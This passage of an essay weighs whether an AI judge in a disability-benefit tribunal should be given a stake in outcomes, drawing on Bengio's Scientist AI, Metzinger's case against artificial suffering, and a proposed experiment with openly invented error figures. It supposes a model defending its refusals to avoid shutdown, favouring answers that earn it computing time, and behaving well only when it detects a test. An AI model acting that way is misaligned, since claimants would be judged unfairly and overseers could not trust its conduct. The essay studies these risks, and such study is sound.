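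If the tribunal shut down models whose decisions were often overturned, a model that wanted to keep running would have a reason to defend its earlier refusals. A court can replace a human judge who has an interest in a case, but every copy of the model might have the same interest. Legal systems have often tried to protect judges from such pressures. American federal judges, for example, can normally keep their jobs for life, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut their pay.

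A defender of stakes could answer that the link to other people's feelings is meant to prevent this selfishness. But someone would have to decide whose feelings to include. A model linked only to Mrs Hallam would be as partial as her sister. If its developers also linked it to taxpayers and other claimants, they would have to choose how much each person's distress counted. Under the weighing claim, that choice is most of what a judge has to work out.

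### A predictor with no stake

Bengio and colleagues propose the opposite design, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains how training might keep the system "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

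Part of the method is to separate what people say from what is true. The training data would record that an assessor wrote that Mrs Hallam showed no distress. The system would treat the claim that she was in pain as a separate hypothesis and estimate its probability from all the evidence. This is meant to let the system explain people's words without copying their aims.

The other part is that developers never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions, or use those results to choose which version to keep. This rules out the kind of selection that Taleb praises among pilots. For example, a tribunal that replaced the predictor whenever higher courts overturned it too often would favour versions that avoid challenges, whether or not they were more accurate.

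Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this is not an absolute guarantee. The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the method will work and argues that even a successful version would fail in the same kinds of ways as AI agents.

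The argument's more serious limit for Mrs Hallam is that it does not cover honest mistakes. One such mistake is enough to lose her the appeal, and the predictor could make one if its data included too little about people like her. Even an accurate predictor might estimate an 80% chance that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes, but somebody else would have to decide how much that should count against the cost of paying her.

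### If the stake hurt

Nobody would injure Judge Brandt's back to make him a better judge. Giving a machine stakes it can feel in order to improve its judgment raises the same objection, and the objection grows with each copy the agency runs.

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Metzinger argues that it is wrong to risk creating suffering on an enormous scale when nobody can yet calculate that risk. He also expects companies to be tempted to build systems that suffer, because suffering could be a powerful way to make a system learn. A state that the system badly wants to end but cannot switch off would motivate it in every task.

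*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. This reply offers little help to anyone who wants to give an AI judge stakes it can feel, because they already assume that a machine can feel.

Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it wants to end, and experience those states as real, without recognising them as representations it has produced. Blocking any one of these conditions would therefore prevent suffering. He quotes Agarwal and Edelman's suggestion that a system lacking only the last condition might still avoid harm to itself, though this would take some additional computing power.

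That might preserve the practical benefits of a felt stake without the suffering. But a machine that had never suffered would lack the experience that is said to give moral knowledge.

### Telling improvement from corruption

Researchers could test the effects of a functional stake without trying to make a model feel anything. They could train two copies of a model on the same cases with the same corrections, but take computing time away from only one copy when it makes a mistake. Then they could give both copies new cases and vary whether the result would affect their computing time. The cases could be invented benefit claims, with set facts about each claimant's abilities and a clear rule for who is entitled, so that the researchers would know the right answers.

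The numbers of errors per 100 cases might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Result doesn't affect computing time | Right answer gains computing time | Wrong answer gains computing time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without a stake | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Copy with a stake | 12 | 6 | 34 | 17.3 |

The copy with a stake made fewer errors on average. It made fewer even in the first column, where it had nothing to gain, which supports the conclusion that the stake helped. But the gap between 6 and 34, which is lost in the averages, shows that it also favoured itself. If the stake had improved its judgment without biasing it, errors would have fallen by about the same amount in all three columns.

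The researchers could then add a link to the claimant's welfare, as Yoshida and Man did, and see whether the gap closed or the model began to award benefits to people not entitled to them. To test the weighing claim, they would need cases that no fixed rule settles, like that of the claimant who knits.

A model with something to lose might also behave well only during the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. The researchers would therefore have to mix the invented claimants into the tribunal's ordinary work and make their files as long and untidy as Mrs Hallam's.
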